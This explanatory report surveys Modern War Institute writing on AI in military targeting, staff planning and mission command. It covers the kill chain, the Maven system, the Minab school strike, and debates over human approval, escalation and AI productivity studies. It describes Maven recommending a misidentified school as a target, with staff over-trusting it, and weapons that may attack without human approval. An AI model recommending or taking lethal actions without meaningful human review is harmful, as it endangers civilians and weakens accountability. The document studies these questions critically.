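# The Modern War Institute at West Point on AI in command, targeting and military decisions

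## The institute, its authors and the military terms they use

The Modern War Institute (MWI) is a research body at the US Military Academy at West Point, New York, where the Army educates future officers. It is part of the academy's Department of Military Instruction. Its staff study recent and current wars, take cadets to former battlefields, hold conferences, and run a website that publishes commentary by officers, scholars and other specialists. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a major subject of that commentary. The authors disagree about whether AI will help commanders decide faster, whether faster decisions are better, and how far soldiers should trust its output.

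### Origins and mission

MWI grew out of a series of campus events. In September 2013, President Obama threatened to strike Syria over its use of chemical weapons, and cadets wanted to talk about it. Major Matt Cavanaugh organized a discussion and called it War Council. Cavanaugh (2015) reports in *War Council* that ten such events drew about 3,000 attendees and that a companion website drew roughly 200,000 visitors in 17 months. A first lieutenant serving in Afghanistan wrote the most-read post. Based on this response, Cavanaugh and a few colleagues proposed a privately funded institute, starting from a one-page sketch.

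The superintendent, the general who heads the academy, approved the concept in December 2014. The Modern War Institute writes that it was founded because the Army had often struggled to adapt to unconventional enemies or to a change in the nature of a conflict, and West Point needed a permanent place to study such changes. When Cavanaugh handed over the website, around May 2015, the institute had an approved starting budget but was not yet running, and its founders still had some money to raise. Its founding director was Liam Collins, a Special Forces colonel who, according to Defense One's *Author Archive*, also directed the Department of Military Instruction and left the Army in 2019. Colonel Patrick Sullivan now directs the institute.

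Private donors remain important to the institute. In a July 2024 fundraising brochure, *The Modern War Institute at West Point*, the West Point Association of Graduates set an endowment target of $32.3 million and put the annual requirement at $1.3 million. According to West Point's *Modern War Institute*, the institute's purpose is to produce new knowledge for the military profession, improve the curriculum, and help the Army solve military problems.

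The Modern War Institute's *Submission Guidelines* invite articles from current and former members of the military and the intelligence community, scholars, other specialists and foreign officers, and especially encourage people in uniform to contribute. They describe the readership as broad and ask authors to avoid jargon. Articles run from 600 to 2,500 words and use hyperlinks instead of footnotes. Most are therefore short argumentative essays, which may draw on an author's long experience in a headquarters but have little room to set out data or a method.

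### Two collections on AI and autonomy

In the summer of 2025, a team from the institute traveled to Germany, Poland and Ukraine to see how drones and other new technology had changed the way both sides fought. According to the Modern War Institute's *The MWI Autonomy Papers*, the trip helped set the theme of the institute's annual Modern War Conference, held on January 13, 2026, and the staff gathered earlier website articles to support it. The resulting collection, the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), has 17 articles. Six are under the heading of artificial intelligence, including Jesse Crifasi's on targeting, Paul Lushenko's on soldiers' trust in AI, and Theo Lipsky's on mission command. The other eleven cover drones, defenses against drones, and cyber and electronic warfare.

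Some of the articles appear considerably older than the year in the title, 2025. The latest dated link in the opening piece, by Jules Hurst, is from 2020, so "today's algorithms" in that piece probably means those of about 2020.

The second collection is the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), issue 2 of the *Modern War Journal*. The journal comes out twice a year, and the West Point class of 1982 funds it. The issue was published in winter 2026 with 15 articles, eight opinion pieces and three interviews. Adam Ropelewski writes on AI and mission command, Christine Hogestyn on people in the kill chain, and Robert Rose, the institute's chief research officer, on AI in staff planning. The issue also includes a cadet's essay on AI in education and an interview with a retired four-star general. The journal takes longer work than the website, including research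 papers of up to 5,000 words, and the Modern War Institute's call for papers opened the issue to "any person in any field." According to the Modern War Institute's *About the Journal*, the next issue was to be about Afghanistan.

### Whose views these are

Every article on the website carries a notice that the views are the author's and not the official position of the academy, the Army or the Department of Defense. In a site-wide notice, shown for example with the Modern War Institute's *Beyond FPVs*, the editors add that they do not screen articles to fit an agenda and do not endorse what they publish. The journal also carries a disclaimer that its contents are the personal opinions of their authors and not an official position of MWI.

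MWI therefore has no position of its own on AI, though individual writers such as Ropelewski and Lushenko do. Even the director writes as one voice among others. In 2025 the site published Benjamin Jensen's proposal that generals compete in wargames, with the results counting toward command and promotion. A year later, as the services prepared to adopt something similar, Sullivan (2026) warned in *How Do You Pick a Good General?* that a more objective test might measure "the wrong thing more precisely."

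Sullivan's foreword to the journal issue comes closest to an institutional position on AI. He writes as "we" and cautions that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk," which few contributors on any side would object to.

The collections offer a range of arguments by people close to the work, but the number of articles for and against a view is not a measure of Army opinion. The editors choose the themes and receive many more submissions than they can publish, and the people who submit are those who like to write.

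### Fighting one battery: the decision cycle and the kill chain

These authors use the same military terms and seldom explain them. One example can illustrate most of them. A brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, is preparing to cross a river. Its drone crew spots an enemy battery, a handful of howitzers, in a wood 15 kilometers beyond the far bank.

The OODA loop is a model of decision-making under competition. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist, divided the process into four parts: observe, orient, decide and act. The drone video is observation. An intelligence officer then orients, or makes sense of the video, by comparing the shapes with known guns, recalling that the enemy set out decoys last week, and noticing a farm beside the wood. The commander decides to fire and a rocket crew acts. Meanwhile the enemy gunners go through their own cycle. They hear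 the drone, guess what will follow and hitch up their guns, and if they finish first, the rockets land on an empty wood.

People who refer to the loop are usually thinking of this race. Boyd gave most weight to orientation, because it governs what people look for and which options occur to them. A brigade that completes the cycle within 90 seconds still wastes its rockets if it fires them at decoys.

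The kill chain is a narrower sequence of steps, from finding one target to striking it and judging the result. A failure at any step stops the attack. American forces describe it in two ways. The joint model, shared by all the services, is F2T2EA (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Joint forces use it mainly for targets that appear too late for the normal planning cycle. The Army's own targeting method is D3A (decide, detect, deliver, assess). Their steps correspond roughly as follows.

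| Joint model (F2T2EA) | What the brigade does | Army method (D3A) |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent step | Before any sighting, the staff ranks enemy guns among the targets most worth attacking, and assigns a drone to look for them and rockets to hit them | Decide |
| Find | The drone crew sees possible guns in the wood | Detect |
| Fix | Analysts confirm what they are and work out an exact position | Detect |
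| Track | The crew keeps watching in case the guns move | Detect |
| Target | Officers choose the weapon, check for civilians and friendly troops, and obtain approval | Deliver |
| Engage | The rocket crew fires | Deliver |
| Assess | The crew looks for wrecked guns, and the staff decides whether to fire again | Assess |

The important difference, in the top row of the table, is that F2T2EA starts with a sighting, while D3A starts with a judgment about what is worth looking for, which the staff makes hours or days earlier. Software that recognizes howitzers in drone video speeds up the steps in the middle of the table but does not change that earlier judgment.

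### Planning and mission command

The staff makes that judgment as part of the military decision-making process, or MDMP, the Army's seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. The brigade first receives its mission from the division above it, in this case to seize the far bank by dawn. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the task requires, what is possible on that ground and what the enemy has, including guns within range of the crossing. It then develops several courses of action, perhaps one to destroy the guns first and another to cross upstream in the dark. Next comes course-of-action analysis, or wargaming, in which officers play through each plan move by move against a colleague who acts as the enemy. The staff compares the plans against set criteria, the commander approves one, and the staff writes and distributes the order. This process can take many hours, while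 striking the guns takes minutes once someone has seen them. An argument for AI in one of these settings does not necessarily apply to the other.

Mission command, the Army's doctrine of decentralized command, covers how much the order should prescribe. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019), known as ADP 6-0, defines it as a way of commanding that lets subordinates make decisions and carry them out on their own authority, to the degree that suits the situation. The idea comes from *Auftragstaktik*, a method that Prussian reformers developed after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They had noticed that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The Army similarly reasons today that war is chaotic, nobody at the top knows enough to make every decision, and the person on the spot can respond sooner.

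The manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Suppose that after the crossing, a captain leading a company toward a road junction comes upon the battery on the move, and the radios are jammed. The captain has a mission order, which sets out what to achieve and why but leaves the method open. The captain also knows the commander's intent, which is to keep enemy artillery off the bridge, and shares the brigade's understanding of where the guns were. Attacking the guns instead of marching on to the junction is disciplined initiative. It works only if the company is competent, the captain and commander trust each other, and the commander has accepted the risk that a subordinate will choose badly.

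Two qualifications in the manual matter for the debate about AI. First, the degree of decentralization depends on the operation. Army doctrine calls for tighter control when many units must coordinate closely, as in a river crossing, and leaves more room for initiative in a pursuit. Second, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so the brigade commander answers for what the captain does.

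According to the manual's introduction, the Army adopted mission command partly because success requires making and carrying out effective decisions faster than the enemy. Advocates of AI in headquarters also promise faster decisions. Ropelewski thinks mission command and AI can reinforce each other if AI improves shared understanding, but warns that leaders who rely on algorithmic recommendations may lose their initiative.

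### Terms that are easy to confuse

A system with a human *in* the loop cannot act until a person approves. Software flags the battery and proposes a strike, but an officer must agree before the launcher fires. A system with a human *on* the loop acts unless a supervisor stops it. Forces accept this mainly for defense against incoming missiles and shells, when waiting for approval would take too long. Ropelewski writes that there is no evidence of any nation using an AI-enabled weapon without a human in the loop. Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI, since some ship-defense guns have had automatic firing modes for decades. Both terms apply regardless of how much the person knows or how long they have to think, so an officer who approves the strike after a five-second glance is still in the loop.

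A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions while a person decides. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting software, is a decision-support system, as is Israel's Gospel, which recommends targets to human officers. A missile-defense gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, even when a person is supervising it.

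Public debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons. Analysts at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argue in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the spread of modern AI into a much wider set of military tasks is more urgent. Most MWI writing on command and targeting concerns decision support, so arguments about "killer robots" often don't apply to it.

The last distinction is between AI that classifies and AI that generates. Targeting relies on classifiers, which assign a label to an input, such as "howitzer" to a patch of an image. Hurst explains that these algorithms match patterns, and do so reliably only when conditions in use resemble those in training. One Google image classifier could identify vehicles on a road but made startling errors when they were overturned. The brigade would have to worry about guns under snow or netting that the training images lacked.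 Hurst would let an identification algorithm run unsupervised only where mistakes do little harm relative to the benefit, where people can reverse them, or where an operator can limit the risk. A spam filter meets these conditions, while a naval mine that distinguishes warships from merchant ships would need an exceedingly small error rate.

Generative AI produces new material, such as a summary of reports, a draft order or three ways of crossing a river. It suits staff work, but while a classifier can mislabel a tractor, a language model may write a fluent plan that relies on a bridge that does not exist. An officer can catch that error only by checking the plan against the map.

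Part of Hurst's account is out of date. Hurst expected algorithms to need explicit training on each kind of object until newer methods matured, but models that learn from images and text together can now often label things they were not specifically trained to recognize. Products that were once separate have also been combined. ARI's analysts cite reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. It is therefore useful to ask which task such a system is performing at a given moment.

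### The doctrine behind the terms

Doctrine is the Army's official account of how it fights, published in numbered manuals and other publications. ADP 6-0, dated July 2019, sets out mission command; *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an Army War College article, treats it as current. FM 3-60 covers Army targeting and D3A, and JP 3-60 covers joint targeting. Doctrine writers moved MDMP from FM 6-0 to FM 5-0 in a reorganization described in the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is a Pentagon concept and lacks the authority of a manual. It is meant to pass data among the sensors, headquarters and weapons of every service and of allied forces, so that the brigade's drone could guide a Navy missile to the battery. The Army's contribution is Next Generation Command and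 Control (NGC2), a new data and software architecture for headquarters.

Doctrine revisions have come faster recently. The Army updated FM 3-0, its main operations manual, in March 2025 to account for constant drone surveillance, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*. A 2026 doctrine note, presented in *ADN 1-26* by the military's media service, DVIDS, tells commanders to replace the single large command post with a network of smaller ones that are harder to find and destroy. A staff spread across several posts depends on its data links even without AI.

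In October 2026, the U.S. Army published *How the Army Fights*, guidance from its vice chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve. In the foreword, LaNeve writes that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time for decisions and require the Army to "sense, decide, move, and strike faster," and he lists AI among the capabilities that must reach units in large numbers. He also describes war as a human contest of wills in which judgment matters. He directs the Army to bring its training, education and doctrine into line with the guidance, so further changes to the manuals are likely.

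## AI in targeting and the argument for faster decisions

LaNeve's call for the Army to strike faster relies on an argument that advocates of military AI often assume and seldom spell out:

1. In combat, the side that completes its decision cycle first gains the advantage.
2. AI shortens the cycle.
3. Armies must therefore adopt AI.

### Does the faster side win?

The first premise is strongest in artillery duels. *AI in Fires and C2*, an article by Army captain Christine Hogestyn in the Modern War Institute's journal, collects figures from Ukraine. Ukrainian crews dig in and camouflage their guns, keep them at least 500 meters apart, and move them after about ten rounds, because by then the firing has revealed their position. According to a 2024 US Army publication, the shortest time Russian forces needed between detecting a target and firing used to be three to seven minutes, and automated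 command systems have cut it by up to half. An army that takes half an hour to approve a strike on guns that move this often will usually hit an empty position.

Bridges, bunkers and headquarters buildings don't move, so an attacker usually loses little by spending another hour checking one. Even in a surprise attack, planners can do the checking beforehand. The main benefit of AI for such targets is that the same staff can process more of them. Advocates tend to use "speed" to mean both this higher volume and quicker reactions, but the artillery duel justifies only quicker reactions.

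Boyd's emphasis on orientation raises another objection, since a commander who misreads the situation and acts quickly only makes the mistake sooner. Acting sooner can also allow the commander to correct course sooner, but only if the result exposes the error, as when a drone watches shells land short. A missile that destroys the building it was aimed at will be recorded as a hit, even if the crew chose the wrong building. Hogestyn concludes that the winner will make "faster, better decisions," which is surely right, but the hard cases are those in which an army has to choose between speed and quality.

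The evidence for the second premise depends on the task. In the same issue of the journal, Robert Rose writes that he has never seen an author cite data showing that AI made units decide faster at a combat training center, where brigades fight realistic exercises. But Rose is writing about staff planning, and he accepts that AI has proved effective in targeting. The time savings in targeting are large and fairly well documented.

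Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion holds only if AI speeds up the step that was holding the force back and doesn't add errors that outweigh the benefit of the time saved. The opponent's AI also matters, because an advantage in speed depends on how fast the opponent is.

### Which AI methods suit which step

In *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published in the Modern War Institute's *Autonomy Papers*, Jesse Crifasi calls time the most compelling measure of AI's effectiveness in targeting. Crifasi starts from a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* that matched eight AI methods to the steps of the joint kill chain, and extends the study's results to D3A, the Army's targeting method.

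| D3A phase | Methods Crifasi recommends | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Game-theory models, decision trees, logistic regression | Anticipate enemy actions, rank the available weapons, choose the effect to aim for |
| Detect | Pattern association, anomaly detection, sensor fusion, deep learning | Recognize targets in sensor data |
| Deliver | Optimization algorithms, prescriptive analytics | Match weapons to targets and time the strikes |
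| Assess | Clustering, correlation models, explainable AI | Interpret images of the damage and estimate its extent |

The methods for the decide phase are old and fairly transparent. A logistic regression adds up weighted factors to produce a probability, so an officer can see which factor affected it most. A decision tree is a series of questions that a person can trace from top to bottom.

Crifasi rejects random forests and generative adversarial networks because neither could provide a justification for its targeting solutions. A random forest pools the votes of many decision trees, so there is no single path to trace. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes imitations and another tries to detect them.

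Naïve Bayes fails for a different reason. It treats every clue as independent. Suppose the odds that an aircraft is hostile start at 1 to 4, and that high speed and high altitude each multiply those odds by four. Naïve Bayes multiplies twice and arrives at 4 to 1, or an 80 percent probability. But if fast aircraft nearly always fly high, the second clue adds almost nothing, and the true odds are about even.

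Crifasi calls opacity a "legal showstopper" because commanders answer personally for whether a strike was necessary and proportionate. Yet the table includes deep learning, and these many-layered neural networks are generally harder to interpret than a random forest. Crifasi also warns that advanced neural networks need huge labeled datasets, which units in the field often lack. Read literally, the article recommends a kind of model for detection that it elsewhere treats as unlawful or impractical.

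The two positions are easier to reconcile if perception is separated from judgment. An officer can check a detection by looking for the howitzer in the image, without knowing how the model found it. Looking at the image cannot confirm a recommendation that a target is worth the likely civilian deaths, so the officer needs to know the reasons for it. On this reading, the ban on black boxes covers the decide and deliver phases, and detection can use any model that works, explainable or not.

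Crifasi does not draw this distinction, and it leaves some gaps. The officer sees only what the model flagged, not what it passed over, and some sensor data is hard to interpret by eye. The legal claim also looks too strong. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and Crifasi names no rule that a well-tested but opaque detector would break.

Crifasi wants commanders to be the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop," but the correct term is "human-in-the-loop." Crifasi also objects that general language models lack the doctrinal definition of "destroy," which is to leave a target unable to do its main job for the rest of the mission. That was a fair objection to off-the-shelf chatbots, but a staff can now give a model the manual along with the question. Even a model that can repeat the definition may still misjudge whether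 a particular strike would meet it.

The article reports no trial of these methods in an Army headquarters. Its mapping is a plausible list of things to test.

### Hogestyn on the approval bottleneck

Hogestyn cites Ivy Sting, an exercise held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the fall of 2025, where the crew of an M777 howitzer received accurate firing data before they had set the gun's spades, the blades that dig into the ground to absorb recoil. The data came from the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), an application within the Army's NGC2 software. AXS will replace an older program that often requires manual input and long troubleshooting. The example covers only one gun crew, and Hogestyn also cites a Reuters report on an Army memo that found deep flaws in the new system. Still, nobody seems to dispute that the calculation itself has become much faster.

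Hogestyn argues that the delay has therefore moved to the people who approve the strike. If a division's drone spots a target, the report may pass through these stages:

1. The division's fires cell receives it.
2. The joint air-ground integration center deals with the risk to aircraft in the area.
3. The division artillery headquarters vets the target by hand.
4. A battalion's fire direction center passes the mission to a battery.
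5. The battery fires.

Experience in Ukraine gives this argument some support. Units with their own drones can fire rapidly, while a system that routes targets through a fire-control headquarters takes about 20 to 30 minutes. The comparison doesn't show how much of that time people spend thinking and how much messages spend waiting to be read, and Hogestyn offers no timings from American headquarters. The stages also keep shells away from friendly aircraft and troops, and Hogestyn acknowledges that very decentralized kill chains tend to waste ammunition on the wrong targets.

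A hypothetical example shows why the problem is still serious. Suppose 30 targets an hour reach a vetting cell that needs three minutes for each. The cell clears 20, so the queue grows by ten an hour. After six hours, 60 targets are waiting and a new arrival will wait three hours, by which time a mobile gun will have moved. The cell can keep up only by cutting its review to two minutes per target. Better detection software alone would make the approval step worse, since doubling the flow to 60 targets an hour would leave one minute for each.

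Hogestyn proposes that AI prepare the decision and a person make it. The software would merge duplicate reports, rank targets by the commander's priorities, and suggest a weapon and a firing unit, taking ammunition stocks into account. An officer would then approve the result, edit it or take over. In the example, if a third of the reports are duplicates, merging them reduces the flow to 20 an hour, and the cell keeps its full three minutes for each one. The case is less clear when software shortens the review itself. That does no harm if it only saves the officer a minute of looking up ammunition, but a good deal may be lost if the officer has a minute less to look at the target.

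The article is less clear about how long the person should keep that role. It says humans should retain final authority, but also that AI should be ready to replace human functions once its error rate in training is much smaller than theirs. Hogestyn compares this to medical imaging, where deep learning already beats clinicians at some diagnostic tasks. But doctors can eventually confirm a diagnosis, and they don't face an enemy who uses decoys. An error rate measured in training is a poor guide to performance against an enemy who is trying to cause errors. Hogestyn acknowledges this danger, along with automation bias, and proposes thorough testing and rules for "all imaginable scenarios." Scenarios that no one has imagined remain a problem, and for those the proposal relies on software that checks in with a person.

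### Maven, from drone video to the war with Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, when drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested and that the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that work, puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map, where image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a box, compare the aircraft or launchers that could reach it, order a strike and watch the outcome.

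This used to require eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used the software to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

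These are the best figures available for the second premise, and they measure output. CSIS also says Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigor, but gives no error rates. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, but no comparable later figures seem to be public.

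In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as CSIS says was possible before. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, but planners prepare a first-day target list in advance, so the rate does not show how long they considered each target. Stanley said in a March talk, summarized in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, that Maven also identified the best-placed unit for a strike and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

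A Pentagon memo of March 9 made Maven a permanent program with its own place in the budget, and the request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related fires network.

### The Minab school strike

On the war's first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 killed. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the mission concluded the United States probably carried out the strike and failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target was military. The US government has not claimed responsibility, but in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

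The missiles appear to have hit the target the planners chose, but the planners were wrong about what the building was. In *UN Report*, written for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) says the mission rejected the idea that an attack on the neighboring military base had hit the school by accident. Military records still listed the building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. But satellite images analyzed by The Washington Post and outside experts, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), show that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder.

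The fullest account of AI's part comes from Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven took in the outdated record and listed the school among its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration had ended the Pentagon's civilian-harm program in 2025. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a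 person made the final decision.

Others blame people rather than AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes this view to its sources and explains that reviewers working from old information had little reason for doubt unless they compared new satellite photographs with earlier ones. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls the American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in 2015, two years before Project Maven began.

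It is fairly well established that bad data caused the error and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, that Maven passed it along. It is still unclear whether speed made the difference. Planners using the old methods would have drawn on the same record and might have made the same mistake, but the hours they took might have given someone the chance to notice a playground. To find out, we would need to know how long the reviewers spent on the site and what they saw on their screens, which the Pentagon has not published. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that commanders had held off on ordering the standard intelligence review. By late October the Pentagon had still not announced when it would release its findings.

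Crifasi worries about models whose recommendations cannot be explained, but in this case a perfectly transparent system would have given a clear explanation, that the database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Crifasi also hopes that AI will eliminate human error from target vetting, whereas here the software seems to have passed a human error along. AI might equally have caught the error, since software is good at comparing old and new images and at checking target lists against public maps. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Whether AI reduces such errors depends largely on whether headquarters use the time it saves for checks like these or for more targets.

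### Human control and the risk of escalation

A person apparently approved the Minab strike. MWI authors differ on whether any weapon has already attacked without such approval. Paul Lushenko opens an article on soldiers' trust in AI by stating that "killer robots," able to find and attack targets without human oversight, have been used in Gaza, Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Ropelewski sees no evidence of AI weapons acting without a human in the loop. They disagree less than they seem to, because Lushenko says that forces have used weapons *capable* of acting alone, which leaves open whether the weapons did so on those occasions. Outside observers can rarely tell, because the wreckage looks the same whether a drone chose its own target or an operator steered it.

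Human approval also protects less when both sides are in a hurry. Two armies in a border crisis might each have fast targeting software. One side's system detects enemy missile launchers leaving their garrison. The launchers may be dispersing for safety, but the commanders know the enemy could find and strike their own launchers within minutes, so they disperse them and assign weapons to targets. The other side's system detects those movements and reports preparations for an attack. Each step is a sensible precaution, but it leaves less time to call the other capital. If a false detection comes then, the officer who must approve a strike has a few minutes to decide and a strong reason not to wait.

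MWI authors have written little about escalation. Neither Crifasi nor Hogestyn discusses it, Lushenko mentions it only as something critics fear, and an article on AI in space by Alexander Anderson lists instability between rival powers among several risks. Hogestyn cites Russian and Chinese progress as a reason for the Army to move faster, but the omission matters because if every army speeds up, the advantage cancels out and all of them have less time to think. An army that refuses to speed up is still worse off in an artillery duel. The risk of escalation therefore favors quick approval for returning fire in a battle already under way, but a deliberately slow decision on whether to fire first.

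## AI in staff planning and its effect on mission command

Staff planning is slower than targeting, and MWI authors disagree about whether AI would make it faster or better. They also disagree about what would happen to mission command if every headquarters planned with the same software.

### The case for automating the data work

The most senior advocate among them is James Mingus, a retired general and former vice chief of staff of the Army. In *Ascend the Cognitive Hierarchy*, which the Modern War Institute published in February 2026, Mingus and Major Zak Daker recall that in the weeks after September 11, 2001, special operations planners spent days collecting basic facts about Afghanistan, such as the height of its mountains and the languages people speak there. The planners went to war with a rudimentary picture of the country.

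Mingus and Daker sort staff work into four layers: data, information, knowledge and understanding. They estimate that leaders have spent perhaps 80 percent of their time on the lower layers and want AI to reverse the proportion. In their example, software combines terrain analysis, the list of enemy units and the enemy's usual methods to produce several possible enemy plans. Staff officers add the current situation and their own plan, and the software then wargames hundreds of courses of action, while a staff working by hand usually has time for two or three.

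Mingus and Daker give no source for the 80 percent figure, and reversing the ratio could mean two things. Suppose a plan takes 100 hours of work, 20 of them spent thinking. If AI cuts the data work from 80 hours to five, the staff finishes in 25 hours but spends no more time thinking than before. If the staff keeps the full 100 hours and cuts the data work to 20, it can think for 80. Mingus and Daker promise both shorter planning cycles and deeper understanding, but each hour saved can go to only one of them.

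They acknowledge that models hallucinate and that overreliance may erode intuition. Their safeguard is that leaders must validate what the software produces.

### Rose's objections

Robert Rose quotes that safeguard in *We See AI Everywhere but in Military Decision-Making*, an article in the Modern War Institute's journal, and asks how leaders can validate a plan if they have skipped the work that would let them judge it. Rose, who served at the combat training centers, never saw a unit there use AI for the MDMP. German division commanders in the Second World War issued orders within two hours of receiving their own, while American brigades, with larger staffs and far more computers, now struggle to do it in 24 hours. The comparison is loose, since a modern order has to coordinate drones, jamming and much else, but it suggests that staffs aren't slow for lack of computing power.

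Rose's first worry is "slop," output that looks authoritative and leaves the reader to find the mistakes. The main evidence is an early-2025 experiment by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. They accepted less than half of the generated code and spent a lot of time checking and repairing it. Afterward they still believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

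The second worry is that a staff that lets software do its mission analysis won't build the mental model it needs to judge a plan, meaning the working picture of a situation that people form by struggling with its details. Rose imagines a battalion planning a breach, in which engineers clear a lane through mines and wire while artillery smoke hides them from the enemy. AI proposes a plan that looks sound. To judge it, the staff must know how long the engineers need, how many smoke rounds the battery has, whether an enemy radar can locate the guns from its position, and how soon the enemy would fire back. The staff must also make the harder judgment of whether the breach is worth losing the battery, given what the battalion may have to do next.

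Third, the Army lacks suitable data for training models. A model trained on the open fighting in Ukraine in 2022 would have misled its users a year later, when the front had hardened. Large computer exercises produce plenty of records, but their simulated soldiers never sleep and their logistics are simplified. The combat training centers are more realistic, but they don't grade units objectively, and they adjust the opposing force so that each brigade meets its training goals. Simplified simulation is also a problem for Mingus and Daker's hundreds of wargames. If the simulation assumes that troops never tire, more runs won't correct the error because every run contains it.

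Rose also reports that Jonathan Pan, who writes in the same issue, observed ten brigades that had received AI software and found all of them still relying on analog tools. Pan's own claim is weaker. He says that he worked with "over ten" brigades in a year and, separately, that the officers he has met still plan with whiteboards and acetate because they are tired of products that are AI in name only. He doesn't say how many of the brigades had the software or what they did with it.

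Pan is chief executive of Exia Labs, so he may have a commercial interest in the remedy he proposes. He calls language models a dead end for tactical planning because they lack a sense of space and time. He would turn maps into navigation meshes, a video-game technique that marks where a character can move, and add models of soil, weather and enemy artillery range. The software could then calculate how a given vehicle would handle a given road in the rain. That seems useful, but Pan's case against language models is weaker than he suggests, because a language model can now pass such a calculation to a specialized program and use the answer.

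### What happened to the programmers

The 19 percent slowdown is now an older result. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time and the newcomers 4 percent less, although both margins of error include no effect. The true gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

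Self-reported gains are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR distrusts even the lower figures, partly because the programmers in its first experiment had badly misjudged their own speed. The gap between speed and value matters for headquarters too, because a staff that can make slides three times as fast may simply make more of them.

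*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI affects a whole organization. The researchers followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered them to double output with AI. Output per developer doubled in the tenth month. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, removed company-wide trends, and estimated that AI was associated with about 1.5 times the output. The gain was concentrated in newer code, and in projects begun before 2022 it was an estimated 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

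Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to check. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality held up, though He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. Other companies have the same problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes code arriving faster than people can review it across many organizations, and cites one firm, StrongDM, that forbids human review altogether.

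An army cannot easily copy that solution. Programmers can run automated tests and undo a bad change the same afternoon, but a brigade can't undo crossing a river in the wrong place. Its commander also remains responsible for the plan, even if no one had time to read it.

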